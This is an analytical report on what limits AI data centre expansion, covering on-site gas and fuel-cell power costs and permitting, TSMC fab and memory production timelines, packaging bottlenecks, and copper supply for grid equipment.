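A manufacturer that expands to 30 GW a year would have half its capacity idle if orders later fell to 15 GW. On GE Vernova's July earnings call, analysts asked whether orders would peak in 2026. Strazik said the boom was still at an early stage, but three months later he reported the slowdown. The company's caution looks reasonable, because more than half of its queue is not yet firm orders.

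As with transformers, a ten-year purchase contract from AI companies would reduce the risk. Reservation fees already reduce it somewhat, but a customer can cancel a reservation for far less than the price of a turbine.

### Smaller turbines and piston engines

Smaller machines are the best evidence that developers can get power sooner by paying more. They include aeroderivative turbines, which are jet engines adapted to generate electricity, and simpler industrial turbines designed for use on the ground. Developers also buy piston engines, which work like car engines but can be 14 metres long.

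The lead times and installation times in the table are December 2025 figures from Pandey and colleagues, except for the wait for a large turbine. The efficiencies of the smaller machines are typical values, and the fuel costs assume gas at $4 per million British thermal units.

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Lead time | Installation | Efficiency | Fuel cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas and steam turbines combined | hundreds of MW | about 5 years | about 2 years | just over 60% | $25 |
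| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks | about 39% | $39 |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months | a few weeks | about 36% | $42 |
| Piston engine | 3–20 MW | 15–24 months | up to 10 months for larger engines | about 45% | $34 |

The waits for small turbines have probably grown since then. Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026) report in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* that turbines sold out quickly and the first open slots are now after 2030. Data centre developers compete with utilities for turbines.

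Utilities buy far fewer piston engines than gas turbines, and manufacturers can expand engine production faster. An engine runs at about 600 to 700°C, so only a few of its parts need expensive nickel and cobalt alloys. The rest can be made of cast iron, steel and aluminium. Many companies can also make the smaller engines, because these are nearly the same as the diesel engines that data centres already use for backup.

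INNIO, which makes the Jenbacher engines popular with data centres, could build 3.5 GW of engines in 2025 and expects its factories to be able to make nearly three times as many, about 10 GW a year, by 2030. That is 23% growth a year, compared with about 11% for GE Vernova's turbines. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level.

A single campus can still take a large share of this output. OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, which was about to open in September 2026, has more than 500 Jenbacher engines of 4.25 MW each. Together they can produce over 2.1 GW, about 60% of the engine capacity INNIO could manufacture in 2025.

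Small machines also make it cheaper to cover breakdowns. Suppose a site needs 100 MW and each machine is out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others. To match the American grid's 99.93% availability, the site needs either fourteen 10 MW engines, which is 40% more capacity than its load, or four 50 MW turbines, which is twice its load.

### What on-site electricity costs

Pandey and colleagues put the total capital cost of small turbines and engines at $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt. Yearly payments on a 15-year loan at 8.5% interest are 12% of the amount borrowed. If the machines run at 70% of capacity on average, these payments add $29 to $39 to the cost of each megawatt-hour, bringing the total including fuel to roughly $70.

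A complete plant that runs without the grid costs much more, because it needs spare machines, batteries and its own electrical equipment. Holbrook and colleagues estimate about $5 billion for each gigawatt of IT capacity. If cooling and losses add 30% to the power the IT equipment uses, the loan costs about $75 per MWh. With $34 for fuel and perhaps $10 for maintenance, the total is about $120 per MWh, or 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Large industrial customers in the United States usually pay 8 or 9 cents.

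Many developers plan to use the on-site plant only until they get a grid connection. If the plant were worthless after five years, its electricity would cost about $200 per MWh. The cost would be lower if the owner kept the machines as backup or sold them. Even $200 is small compared with an AI site's revenue of about $1,600 per MWh.

### Fuel cells, solar panels and batteries

Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They emit much less of the pollution that regulators limit, although they still release carbon dioxide. They are around 55% efficient when new, so they use less gas than an engine, but they cost considerably more to buy. Crews can install them within weeks.

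Nearly all fuel cell orders go to Bloom Energy. The data centre company Nebius switched from gas-burning generators to 328 MW of Bloom's fuel cells at its first American data centre with on-site power, partly because it expected to get permits more easily.

Solar panels with batteries need no gas supply. In Sparks, Nevada, Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a small data centre since June 2025 on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months. That would mean about 70 hours of downtime a year, compared with six on the average American grid.

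A data centre campus that draws a steady 1 GW uses 24 GWh a day. Supplying it with solar power in a sunny place, where panels average a quarter of their rated output, would take 4 GW of panels, plus batteries to store about 16 GWh for the night. At $1.2 million per megawatt of panels and $200,000 per megawatt-hour of batteries, that would cost $8 billion, or about $110 per MWh on the same 15-year loan. This is close to the price of on-site gas, but the design only covers an average day. A week of winter cloud would shut the site down unless it also had gas generators or a grid connection.

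### How much on-site power is on order

SemiAnalysis has the most detailed public count of these projects. By September 2026 it had recorded 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centres. Developers placed about 20 GW of that in the second quarter. It counted 22 manufacturers with orders of several hundred megawatts or more, up from 12 a year earlier.

Only a small part of this equipment is running. SemiAnalysis expected on-site plants to power about 3 GW of American IT capacity by the end of 2026, but elsewhere in the same article it described 3 GW as already running. Outsiders can check these totals only by buying the project-level data from SemiAnalysis, which finds customers more easily when the market is growing fast. The totals do exclude projects that have only been announced.

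At the ratios of generation to computing in two current projects, 75 GW of equipment would run 40 to 50 GW of computers, more than all the AI sites in the world use today. Shackelford County has about 1.5 MW of engines for each megawatt of IT capacity, and Oracle's planned campus in New Mexico has nearly 1.9 MW of generation per megawatt.

Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site capacity to more than double each year for several years. If it doubled exactly each year from 3 GW at the end of 2026, it would reach 6 GW in 2027, 12 GW in 2028, 24 GW in 2029 and 48 GW in 2030. Even at that pace, developers would need until about 2030 to install what they have already ordered.

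### Can a power plant pay for itself in 20 days?

SemiAnalysis explains the rush to build power plants at data centres by comparing their cost with the revenue they make possible. A plant for 1 GW of IT capacity costs about $5 billion. An AI developer that sells access to its models can take in $100 billion a year from that gigawatt and keep more than 90% of it after the direct costs of serving customers. The plant therefore costs about 18 days of revenue, or 20 days of gross profit.

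The revenue figure of $100 billion a year per gigawatt is far too high for an average site. The 44 GW of AI data centres worldwide have roughly 34 GW of IT capacity, so at that rate they would earn $3.4 trillion a year. That is more than a tenth of the American economy and over four times what Epoch AI expects the hyperscalers to invest in 2026. Many chips train new models or serve free users, and neither use brings in revenue directly.

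In December 2025, SemiAnalysis itself used a figure of $10 billion to $12 billion a year for a cloud company that rents out its computers. The $100 billion figure is for a developer that fills every chip with paying customers. The lower figure is a safer basis for judging whether an ordinary site should build its own plant.

The decision is much closer at the lower revenue figure of $10 billion a year. The developer then has about $4 billion a year left after paying for hardware and electricity, so the site has to open 15 months early to earn back the plant's $5 billion cost. Engines ordered today would take 25 to 34 months to arrive and start running, if the slowest installation time applies. A grid connection takes about four years, so the developer would gain 14 to 23 months, which might only just cover the cost.

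This calculation somewhat understates the value of the power plant, which also replaces most of the electricity bill and still has value after the grid connection arrives. With revenue of $30 billion per gigawatt, the developer would earn back the $5 billion in less than three months. AI developers with popular products can therefore easily justify on-site power, while companies that rent out chips can justify it only if the grid connection is long delayed or a customer will pay for speed.

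### What delays a plant after the order

The first obstacle is finance. A developer could once secure a large grid connection for a few million dollars and then sell the site at a profit. A gigawatt site without a grid connection needs billions, including large deposits on equipment. Lenders want a contract with a reliable customer before they lend, but the customer wants a believable opening date, which the developer cannot give without paying the deposits.

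A rich AI company can pay the deposits itself or guarantee the loan. Smaller developers increasingly use companies such as VoltaGrid, which own the generators and sell the power under long-term contracts. But a customer that signs separate contracts for the building and the power may have to pay for one while the other is late.

Air permits are harder to speed up with money. American regulators assess a plant by how much it could emit if it ran at full power all year. In areas with clean air, a gas plant of the usual on-site type faces a full federal review if it could emit more than 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that engines with good pollution controls would reach that limit at about 259 MW. In Dallas and Houston, where air quality is poor, the limit is 25 tons, which the same engines would reach at 26 MW.

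By law, regulators must decide on a full review within a year of a complete application, but they can take months to accept an application as complete. Developers can buy cleaner equipment, accept a legal cap on running hours, or build in a state with easier rules. In Texas, a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant got its permit in less than a month for a $900 fee, though the permit was not evidence that the project had a customer, funding or a gas supply.

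A plant also needs a firm contract for gas, because a pipeline company can cut off customers without one when supplies are tight. A 13-mile pipeline in Louisiana will take 19 months from the federal application to the first delivery of gas. Pipelines within Texas need fewer approvals, so some developers build their own. These developers usually cannot force landowners to sell, so a single refusal can make them change the route.

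The generators also need transformers, switchgear and control systems, often of the same types that the data centre itself needs. Holbrook and colleagues think this equipment is increasingly replacing generators as the main concern. Crews to install it are also scarce.

A plant without a grid connection has to absorb every change in demand on its own. Thousands of AI chips can start and stop calculating together, which makes the load jump several times a second. On a large grid, the combined weight of many spinning generators smooths out such jumps. An off-grid plant needs batteries or heavy flywheels to smooth them.

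Short circuits are harder to detect at sites that rely on batteries, solar panels or fuel cells. A spinning generator briefly delivers five to ten times its normal current into a fault, which is enough for a circuit breaker to detect. The power electronics at these sites usually limit the current to less than twice the normal level, so the breaker may fail to trip. Engineers can solve this with extra spinning machines and different controls, which add to the cost.

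### A working plant in Memphis

xAI's first Memphis site shows how much money can do when suitable equipment already exists. xAI avoided the factory queue by renting 16 MW turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure. It also used 34 truck-mounted engine systems from VoltaGrid. The site later moved to grid power.

The computers' demand for power jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which put damaging strain on the turbine shafts. xAI added 150 MW of Tesla batteries to smooth out these jumps.

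For its second site, xAI put the computers in Tennessee and the power plant just across the state line in Mississippi. Mississippi treated the plant's trailer-mounted turbines as temporary equipment, which let xAI run them for up to 12 months without an air permit. Opponents are challenging this exemption in federal court. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity.

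Few companies can copy the Memphis plan exactly, because rental firms own a limited number of turbines and the ones xAI rents are not available to others.

### A delayed plant in New Mexico

Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico is a campus for OpenAI with a planned 1.3 GW of IT capacity. In November 2025, its developer applied to build two gas plants and asked for emission limits just below the 250-ton threshold. One of the plants could emit 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at full power, but the developer promised to keep it to 248.9 tons.

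State regulators said they could not realistically enforce a limit so close to the threshold, and the developer lowered both caps to 245 tons. The public then sent in 7,155 comments, and the state agreed to hold a hearing. In April 2026 the developer withdrew the applications and switched to 2.45 GW of Bloom fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons a year.

The cleaner design did not end the delay. On 23 August the New Mexico Supreme Court halted the permit process while it considered the case, and on 1 September it refused to let the process resume. The regulator had been due to decide by 23 November.

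The fuel cells would also have had no gas. A pipeline company was supposed to start deliveries on 15 August 2026, but by then it had no approved route and had laid no pipe. It postponed the start to February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expected the first gas in April or May 2027 and enough for the full site in mid-2028.

At $10 billion of revenue per gigawatt, a year's delay to the whole campus would cost $13 billion. Oracle and OpenAI can afford almost any equipment that would avoid such a loss, and the switch to fuel cells has already changed the project's whole design. But no payment could make the court or the pipeline regulator decide sooner.

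### New supply and outbidding other buyers

Sales of factory slots are the clearest case of a buyer paying to move up the queue. The sellers are companies that ordered turbines without having a site for them, or whose projects failed. In the best-documented sale, the buyer paid 16% above the original price for a slot, or 46% with all costs included. Such buyers get a turbine within about two years instead of five, but the factory builds the same number of turbines as before.

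Planned expansions at GE Vernova and INNIO would together add roughly 40 GW of supply by the end of 2030, for customers of every kind around the world. GE Vernova would build about 111 GW between mid-2026 and the end of 2030, 21 GW more than if its output stayed at 20 GW a year. If INNIO's capacity grows steadily to 10 GW a year, it could make about 37 GW of engines from 2026 to 2030, roughly 20 GW more than at its 2025 rate.

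AI data centres have already ordered 75 GW. Even if they got every extra machine from both companies, they would still need another 35 GW. Caterpillar, Bloom and other expanding companies could supply much of it, as could newcomers such as South Korea's Doosan Enerbility, which booked a 1.9 GW turbine order for xAI. Any remainder would have to come from utilities, factories and other countries.

Engines and fuel cells bought for data centres mostly add to total supply, because manufacturers are expanding production largely to serve data centres. Large turbines delivered before 2028 would mostly have gone to another buyer, since GE Vernova plans little growth in output until then. Other electricity users lose less than the full capacity of these turbines, though. If the data centre had waited for the grid, its utility would have needed more generating capacity to serve it and might well have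 ordered the same turbine.

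## How fast chip and memory production can grow

A campus with its own power plant still needs processors and memory, and the fabs that make them take longer to build than a gas-engine plant. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. If TSMC decided on a fab in December 2026, it would start production between late 2028 and late 2029 and reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031.

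### Why a fab takes years

A large fab costs more than $20 billion, of which the building accounts for $4 billion to $6 billion. Those figures come from Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a construction company that has worked on close to 300 fabs, as reported by Semiconductor Digest. The work goes roughly like this:

1. Builders put up the shell and the cleanroom, which can cover 40,000 square metres. Fans push filtered air down from the ceiling and out through the floor, because a speck of dust can ruin a circuit. The floor must also hardly vibrate.
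2. Suppliers deliver about 2,000 machines. Many take 12 to 18 months to arrive, so the chipmaker orders them while the builders are still at work. Nobody can install them until the air is clean.
3. Fitters connect the machines to power, ultrapure water, gases and exhaust pipes. Each machine needs about 50 connections on average.
4. Engineers run test wafers and adjust the machines until the results match those of an existing fab.
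5. The fab begins to sell chips, and engineers spend months finding and removing the causes of defects.

The hardest chipmaking machines to obtain use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns, and only ASML makes them. Each machine produces the light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin a second, then steers it with mirrors in a vacuum because air and glass would absorb it. ASML buys the mirrors from a single supplier, Zeiss. A chipmaker that offers more money can therefore get a machine that would have gone to a rival, but ASML needs years to increase production. Patel's forecast of 100 machines a year by 2030 implies that production will grow only about 9% a year.

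Fabs take longer to build in the United States than in Taiwan, though estimates of the gap differ. CSET's *No Permits No Fabs*, a Georgetown University study of 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020, found that the average time from groundbreaking to production was 654 days in Taiwan, 736 in the United States and 682 worldwide, according to TrendForce. Blaschitz describes a much wider gap, with about 20 months for one very large fab in Taiwan and 38 months for fabs in the United States. His American figure includes permits and design, and covers recent fabs, which are larger than most in the CSET study. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* also points out that American builders don't work around the clock.

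Blaschitz says construction costs about twice as much in the West, although the machines cost about the same. That would add $5 billion to the cost of a fab whose building would otherwise cost $5 billion. AI companies could easily pay that, but they would still get their chips up to a year and a half later than from Taiwan.

They could save more time by paying for cleanrooms before anyone needs them. The building is the slowest part of a fab to complete but at most 30% of its cost. A chipmaker with an empty, finished cleanroom could respond to new demand as soon as the machines arrived. The risk is that demand falls and the owner has spent $5 billion on a cleanroom it doesn't need. When an analyst asked about this approach in April, Wei said only that TSMC was speeding up both cleanroom construction and machine purchases.

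### Raising the share of working chips

A new fab produces many faulty chips at first, and large AI processors suffer most. If fatal defects fall at random on the wafer, a simple formula gives the share of chips that work:

**share of working chips ≈ e^(−A × D)**

where A is the area of one chip in square centimetres and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Suppose a new line starts with 0.3 defects per square centimetre and engineers reduce that to 0.1. For a phone chip of 1 square centimetre, the working share rises from 74% to 90%. For an AI chip of 8 square centimetres, it rises from 9% to 45%, so the same number of wafers gives five times as many good chips. Actual losses are smaller, because manufacturers can switch off a faulty section and sell the rest of the chip.

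Engineers can't speed up improvements to the manufacturing process much. A wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months, so it can take that long to confirm that a change has helped. More money buys more test wafers and inspection machines, but it doesn't shorten the time each wafer takes.

### Moving 3-nanometre wafers from phones to AI

Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI's share of output from TSMC's 3-nanometre process, N3, will rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027. If total output stayed level, that shift would give AI companies about 45% more wafers. Taking the remaining 14% of output would then increase their supply by only 16%.

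Chiam and colleagues also worked out how many AI processors TSMC could make from wafers that phone makers gave up. They compared two designs, Nvidia's Rubin and Google's TPU v7:

| Share of 2026 smartphone wafers moved to AI | Wafers | Extra Rubin processors | Or extra TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
| 25% | about 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

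If each Rubin needs about 3 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, 700,000 of them would use about 2 GW. That is a tenth of the growth Ontiveros and colleagues expect in American data centres in 2026. TSMC's total wafer output would stay the same, but phone makers would get a quarter fewer wafers.

The estimate may be cautious. It implies about six Rubins per wafer, but a wafer has room for about 30 before accounting for defects. Some of the wafers would presumably go to the ordinary processors and network chips that accompany each Rubin, since TSMC makes many of those on N3 too.

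Phone makers may give up wafers without a direct offer from AI companies. AI demand has raised memory prices, which makes phones more expensive and reduces sales. Chiam and colleagues saw signs that phone sales would fall by more than 10% in 2026, although phone companies had placed orders expecting slight growth. Some phone makers were also planning to move to TSMC's newer 2-nanometre process, N2, so they no longer wanted some of the N3 wafers that go to AI.

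AI companies can't outbid everyone for the rest, because TSMC doesn't sell wafers to the highest bidder. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei joked that he would like to charge four or five times as much, but said his customers could not survive it. In April he had said that TSMC does not play favourites. Chiam and colleagues still conclude that AI customers get clear priority, because their chips sell for more and their demand accounts for most of TSMC's growth.

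Long commitments do more to expand chip production than high bids. Apple's payments to TSMC grew from almost nothing in 2013 to more than $23 billion in 2025, according to SemiAnalysis. For over a decade, only Apple could afford to fund the most advanced capacity in advance on a large scale, but Nvidia now can too. This funding gets new fabs built, but the customer has to commit years before it needs the chips.

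### TSMC's new 3-nanometre fabs

TSMC does not usually expand a process once it has reached its planned capacity, but it has made an exception for N3. It is building or planning four more N3 fabs. Their opening dates come from Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026), and the last column adds the one to two years that Wei says a fab needs to reach full output.

| Fab | Production begins | Full output |
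|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan, already under construction | first half of 2027 | first half of 2028 to first half of 2029 |
| Arizona, second fab | third quarter of 2027 | third quarter of 2028 to third quarter of 2029 |
| Tainan, announced in October 2026 | first half of 2028 | first half of 2029 to first half of 2030 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | 2028 | 2029 to 2030 |

TSMC expects to open the newest Tainan fab within 21 months of announcing it, about as fast as the Taiwanese project Blaschitz described. Even so, the four fabs will add few wafers in 2027. Most will arrive in 2028 and 2029.

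Meanwhile, TSMC is getting more out of its existing fabs by converting machines from its 5-nanometre process to N3 and moving some production steps to other fabs. Chiam and colleagues expected these measures to push N3 output above the lines' official capacity in the second half of 2026. The conversions also have a drawback for AI, because TSMC makes Nvidia's previous processor, Blackwell, on a version of the 5-nanometre process.

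TSMC isn't short of money. It held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, which includes a Chinese transcript of the October earnings call. It plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity in 2026, compared with $101 billion in the previous three years combined. It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so reaching its target would take at least $19 billion in the last quarter, well above the $15.7 billion it spent in its highest-spending quarter so far this year. Some of the money covers higher prices for the same machines, which Wei gave in July as one reason for the bigger budget.

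TSMC also holds back because it fears building too much. Wei said in July that he believes each customer's forecast, but "all the truth together is not a truth." If three AI developers each expect to win the same users, their orders will add up to more chips than the market needs. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate before it commits to a fab.

Wei still sees a large shortage. In October he said he could not tell whether it would grow or shrink, because customers keep raising their orders (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). TSMC had nearly 20 factories under construction by then and expected to more than double its yearly N2 capacity in 2027. As AI companies move to N2, they will depend less on the N3 fabs.

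Some customers are also trying to fund their own fabs. Elon Musk's companies are planning a chip factory called Terafab, and TSMC is discussing whether it could use some of the capacity. Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any shared fab. Customers can evidently pay for the building and the machines, but they also need engineers who know how to make the process work.

AI chip sales are still growing quickly despite the shortage. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter, across all AI chips, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Its *AI scaling* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled, because newer chips made the average one about 20% more powerful. A wafer shortage therefore limits the number of chips more than it limits computing power.

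### Memory for AI, phones and PCs

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory. Each chip in an HBM stack loses space to vertical connections, and one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer has a 98% chance of being good, 85% of eight-layer stacks work but only 78% of twelve-layer stacks do. Several AI processors are now moving from eight layers to twelve. Chiam and colleagues expect that multiple of wafer area to approach four with HBM4, the generation that arrived in 2026.

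A memory maker that moves a wafer from ordinary memory to HBM therefore gives up three bits of ordinary memory for every bit of HBM it gains. The figures from Chiam and colleagues imply that HBM makes up about 9% of the memory bits that customers want in 2026. At that ratio, HBM takes about 22% of the wafer area.

Most of the remaining supply goes to phones, PCs and ordinary servers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that if sales of consumer devices fell by 25%, memory makers would have 27.7 billion gigabits to sell elsewhere, equal to nearly 80% of the year's demand for HBM. But the same wafers would yield only a third as many bits of HBM, enough to raise the HBM supply by about 27%. If nobody bought any consumer devices, the HBM supply could roughly double.

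Sales are very unlikely to fall that far. Chiam and colleagues expected a drop of 10 to 15% and thought memory makers had already planned for it. A 10% drop would free about 3% of all memory, which is enough wafers to raise HBM supply by about 10%.

Each new processor also carries more HBM. Nvidia's Rubin has 50% more than the original Blackwell, and its successor, Rubin Ultra, will have about four times as much as Rubin. If the HBM supply doubled while every processor needed four times as much, Nvidia could finish only half as many processors, though each would be much more powerful.

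AI servers need ordinary memory as well as HBM. Nvidia's Vera, the general-purpose processor that accompanies Rubin, comes with 1,536 GB of ordinary memory, three times as much as its predecessor. Two Rubins share one Vera, so each Rubin accounts for 768 GB of ordinary memory, along with its own 288 GB of HBM. If HBM takes four times as much wafer area per gigabyte, those 288 GB use as much area as 1,152 GB of ordinary memory. Ordinary memory therefore takes about 40% of the wafer area used for each Rubin's memory, and moving too many wafers to HBM would leave AI servers short of ordinary memory.

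Memory makers raise their prices more freely than TSMC does. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, while TSMC's own was about 68%. An AI company willing to pay more can probably get extra memory more easily than extra N3 wafers. Until new factories open, though, it would mostly be taking memory from other buyers and raising the makers' profits.

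SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung make nearly all the world's HBM. At the start of 2026, SK Hynix planned to open the first hall of a new complex at Yongin, South Korea, in early 2027, and Micron expected the first wafers from a new factory in Idaho in mid-2027. If these factories take as long as TSMC's to reach full output, they will reach it in 2028 or 2029.

New factories won't remove every limit. TechInsights' *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* (2026) argues that stacking and bonding the chips is becoming the harder problem. Nvidia wants HBM4 to run at about 11 gigabits per second on each connection, and Chiam and colleagues report that memory makers struggle to reach that speed without rejecting too many stacks. Nvidia could increase the supply without new factories by accepting slower memory, but its processors would spend more time waiting for data.

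### Why packaging eased and tightened again

Advanced packaging held back the supply of AI chips in 2023 and 2024. TSMC's CoWoS method places processors and memory side by side on a thin base layer whose wiring connects them. That wiring is much coarser than the circuits on the chips, so packaging lines need no EUV machines and take less time to build than fabs. TSMC spends only 10 to 20% of its capital budget on packaging, testing and mask making combined.

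By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues considered packaging supply tight but easing. TSMC had expanded its capacity, and customers could also go to the packaging companies ASE and Amkor. Nvidia used Amkor to package some H200 processors meant for China. Amazon and Google had started to adopt EMIB, Intel's rival packaging method. TSMC also had no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it could not make.

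Four months later, Wei said packaging was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's alternative. The situation may well have changed in those four months, since N3's share of TSMC's wafer revenue rose from 25% in the first quarter to 33% in the third, so more advanced wafers were reaching the packaging lines. Wei also mentioned a shortage of the machines that test finished chips.

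Larger packages use up capacity faster too. TSMC now sells packages five times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, which is about 858 square millimetres, and is developing packages nine and fourteen times that area. By area alone, a standard wafer has room for 16 of the current packages but only five of the largest, and bigger rectangles waste more space at the wafer's round edge. TSMC has built a pilot line that uses rectangular panels to avoid this waste, but in April it did not expect production for a couple of years.

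Packaging is still the step where money helps fastest, because several companies can do the work and none of them needs an EUV machine. But a customer that switches to Intel has to adapt its design to a different packaging method, so new suppliers don't ease the shortage immediately.

### Idle chips and empty halls

Idle equipment can help to show whether chips, buildings or power set the limit:

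| Observation | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Chips in storage, waiting for a place to run | Power or buildings are the limit |
| Finished halls without power | Power is the limit |
| Finished halls with power but no chips | Chips are the limit |
| Few idle chips or empty halls | Developers have matched their orders, and either could be the limit |

The clearest reports of idle equipment date from late 2025 and suggest that the cause was a shortage of power. In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that his problem was a lack of powered buildings to put chips in, rather than the supply of chips, and that chips could sit in inventory as a result. At about the same time, two finished data centres in Santa Clara, California, stood empty because the local utility could not yet supply them with power.

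Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that chips, rather than power, are the bottleneck, but much of it comes from companies with an interest in the matter. According to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, said in January that he had asked cloud companies about power and they had told him TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. They said they had started work on their power supply five or six years earlier. That was before the AI boom, so those plans are unlikely to cover all the sites they want now. Cloud companies also have a reason to tell their chip supplier that they are ready for more chips.

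TSMC has since checked for itself. Wei said in July that it looks at the location, construction and racks of AI data centres to make sure its chips will not go into storage. In October, he said TSMC had sent teams to inspect building progress and power supplies in the United States, and that the cloud companies were well prepared. These checks are better evidence than the customers' assurances because TSMC would lose billions on unneeded fabs if its inspectors were wrong, though it also wants investors to believe in the boom.

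In early 2026, Chiam and colleagues asked every specialist AI cloud company they knew for a small cluster, and none had one free. Scarce rental capacity is weaker evidence of a chip shortage, because a power shortage could also cause it.

How owners use their old chips could help distinguish the two explanations. A company with new processors in storage and no spare power would have good reason to remove its Nvidia Hoppers, because newer chips do several times as much work per watt. Rising rents for Hoppers suggest that many owners preferred to keep them running, which fits a shortage of new chips better than a shortage of power. This evidence isn't conclusive, because many older halls lack the liquid cooling that the newest racks need.

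Chips are probably the tighter limit in 2026 and 2027 for the large cloud companies, which secured sites and power early. Power could become the tighter limit again in 2028 and 2029, as the new N3 fabs and memory factories approach full output. Developers without a site already face a power shortage, since getting a grid connection takes about twice as long as filling even a large order of processors.

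## Metals, electrical steel and trade restrictions

Makers of transformers, turbines and chips depend on other companies for materials. Copper, aluminium and ordinary steel trade in huge world markets, where AI companies are among many buyers. A few specialised inputs, such as the electrical steel in transformer cores and the gallium in some lasers, come from a handful of producers. An AI company can outbid almost any other buyer for copper, but it cannot buy a metal at any price if the seller has no licence to export it.

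### Copper in a 1 GW data centre

Engineers measure transformer capacity in gigavolt-amperes (GVA), and one GVA can carry about 1 GW. Yao and Dvorkin estimate that data-centre transformers contain about 280 tonnes of copper per GVA, and that a site needs 1.25 GVA of transformer capacity per gigawatt of demand. The transformers for a 1 GW site therefore contain about 350 tonnes of copper, or 0.0015% of the roughly 23 million tonnes the world's mines produce each year. Even at $15,000 a tonne, this copper would cost about $5 million.

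Cables, earthing and cooling equipment contain far more copper than the transformers. The copper industry often quotes 27 tonnes per megawatt for a whole data centre, though that figure comes from an older site and may not fit AI campuses. At that rate, a 1 GW site would need 27,000 tonnes, and the 21 GW of data centres that Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add in 2026 would need 567,000 tonnes, or 2.5% of annual world mine output.

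Miners can't respond quickly to extra demand of that size. A new copper mine typically takes more than 15 years from discovery to production, and even a fully permitted mine takes around three years to build. In the meantime, other users have to give up some copper. If they cut their use by 0.3% for every 1% rise in price, the price must rise by about 8% to free up 2.5% of the supply. That would add roughly $32 million to the cost of a 1 GW site, or 0.1% of its $30 billion budget.

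Charles River Associates, a consultancy that forecasts data-centre demand for PJM, thinks copper has the greatest potential supply risk of any material in the build-out, with the risk highest between 2027 and 2030 (S&P Global's *Gas turbine, copper supply seen as near-term data center constraints in PJM* (2026)). Copper could well become scarce in those years, but builders, carmakers and small utilities would cut their copper use long before an AI company did.

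### The Johns Hopkins model of grid equipment

The most detailed case for a metals limit is the Johns Hopkins study by Yao and Dvorkin. It covers transformers, the electronics that connect solar farms, wind turbines and batteries to the grid, uninterruptible power supplies and car chargers. The model works in four steps:

1. **Count the equipment the country will need.** Yao and Dvorkin estimate how much equipment is already in service and how fast it wears out. In their main case, half of all transformers last at least 46 years. They add the equipment for new demand, including 5.67 GVA of transformers for each gigawatt of new generation, because electricity passes through several transformers on its way to the user.
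2. **Convert the equipment into metal.** An ordinary transformer contains about 1,030 tonnes of steel and 66 tonnes of copper per GVA. A solar inverter contains 2,640 tonnes of steel and 370 tonnes of copper per GVA.
3. **Estimate the metal available.** Manufacturers rarely publish how much they can build, so the model uses metal supply as a stand-in. A database of world trade gives the metal that goes into electrical machinery of all kinds, and the model assigns 4.6% of it to grid equipment.
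4. **Share out the metal.** For each of ten metals, the total used in a year cannot exceed the supply. The model first builds complete sets of equipment in fixed proportions. It gives any metal left over to grid transformers, then to equipment for power plants, and finally to data centres and car chargers.

The model finds no shortage in 2025 or 2026. Copper runs out in 2027 in both the moderate and the high-growth scenarios, and the shortage then grows:

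| Scenario for 2030 | Shortage of all equipment | Shortage of grid transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate growth | 120 GVA (16.0%) | none |
| High growth | 270 GVA (28.5%) | 14.5% |
| High growth, equipment wears out sooner | 274 GVA (28.6%) | 12.6% |
| High growth, trade disruption | 343 GVA (36.2%) | 25.0% |
| High growth, 10% fewer transformers needed | 194 GVA (22.3%) | 5.0% |

In the trade disruption scenario, metal supplies from countries outside a list of American allies, trade partners and neutral states fall by 70%. Nickel then runs out as well as copper. In the last scenario, utilities use sensors to run transformers harder in cool weather, so they need fewer of them. This relieves the transformer shortage but has almost no effect on shortages of the other equipment.

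Tuddenham reports that data centres could account for up to two-thirds of the shortage. That share must include the power plants and grid equipment that serve them, because equipment at data centres and car chargers makes up only 15% of the missing capacity in the high-growth scenario.

### Why copper is unlikely to be the real limit

Ending the modelled shortage of 270 GVA would take about 82,000 tonnes of copper, even if every missing item were the most copper-heavy type in its group. That is less than 0.4% of world mine output and would cost about $1.2 billion at $15,000 a tonne.

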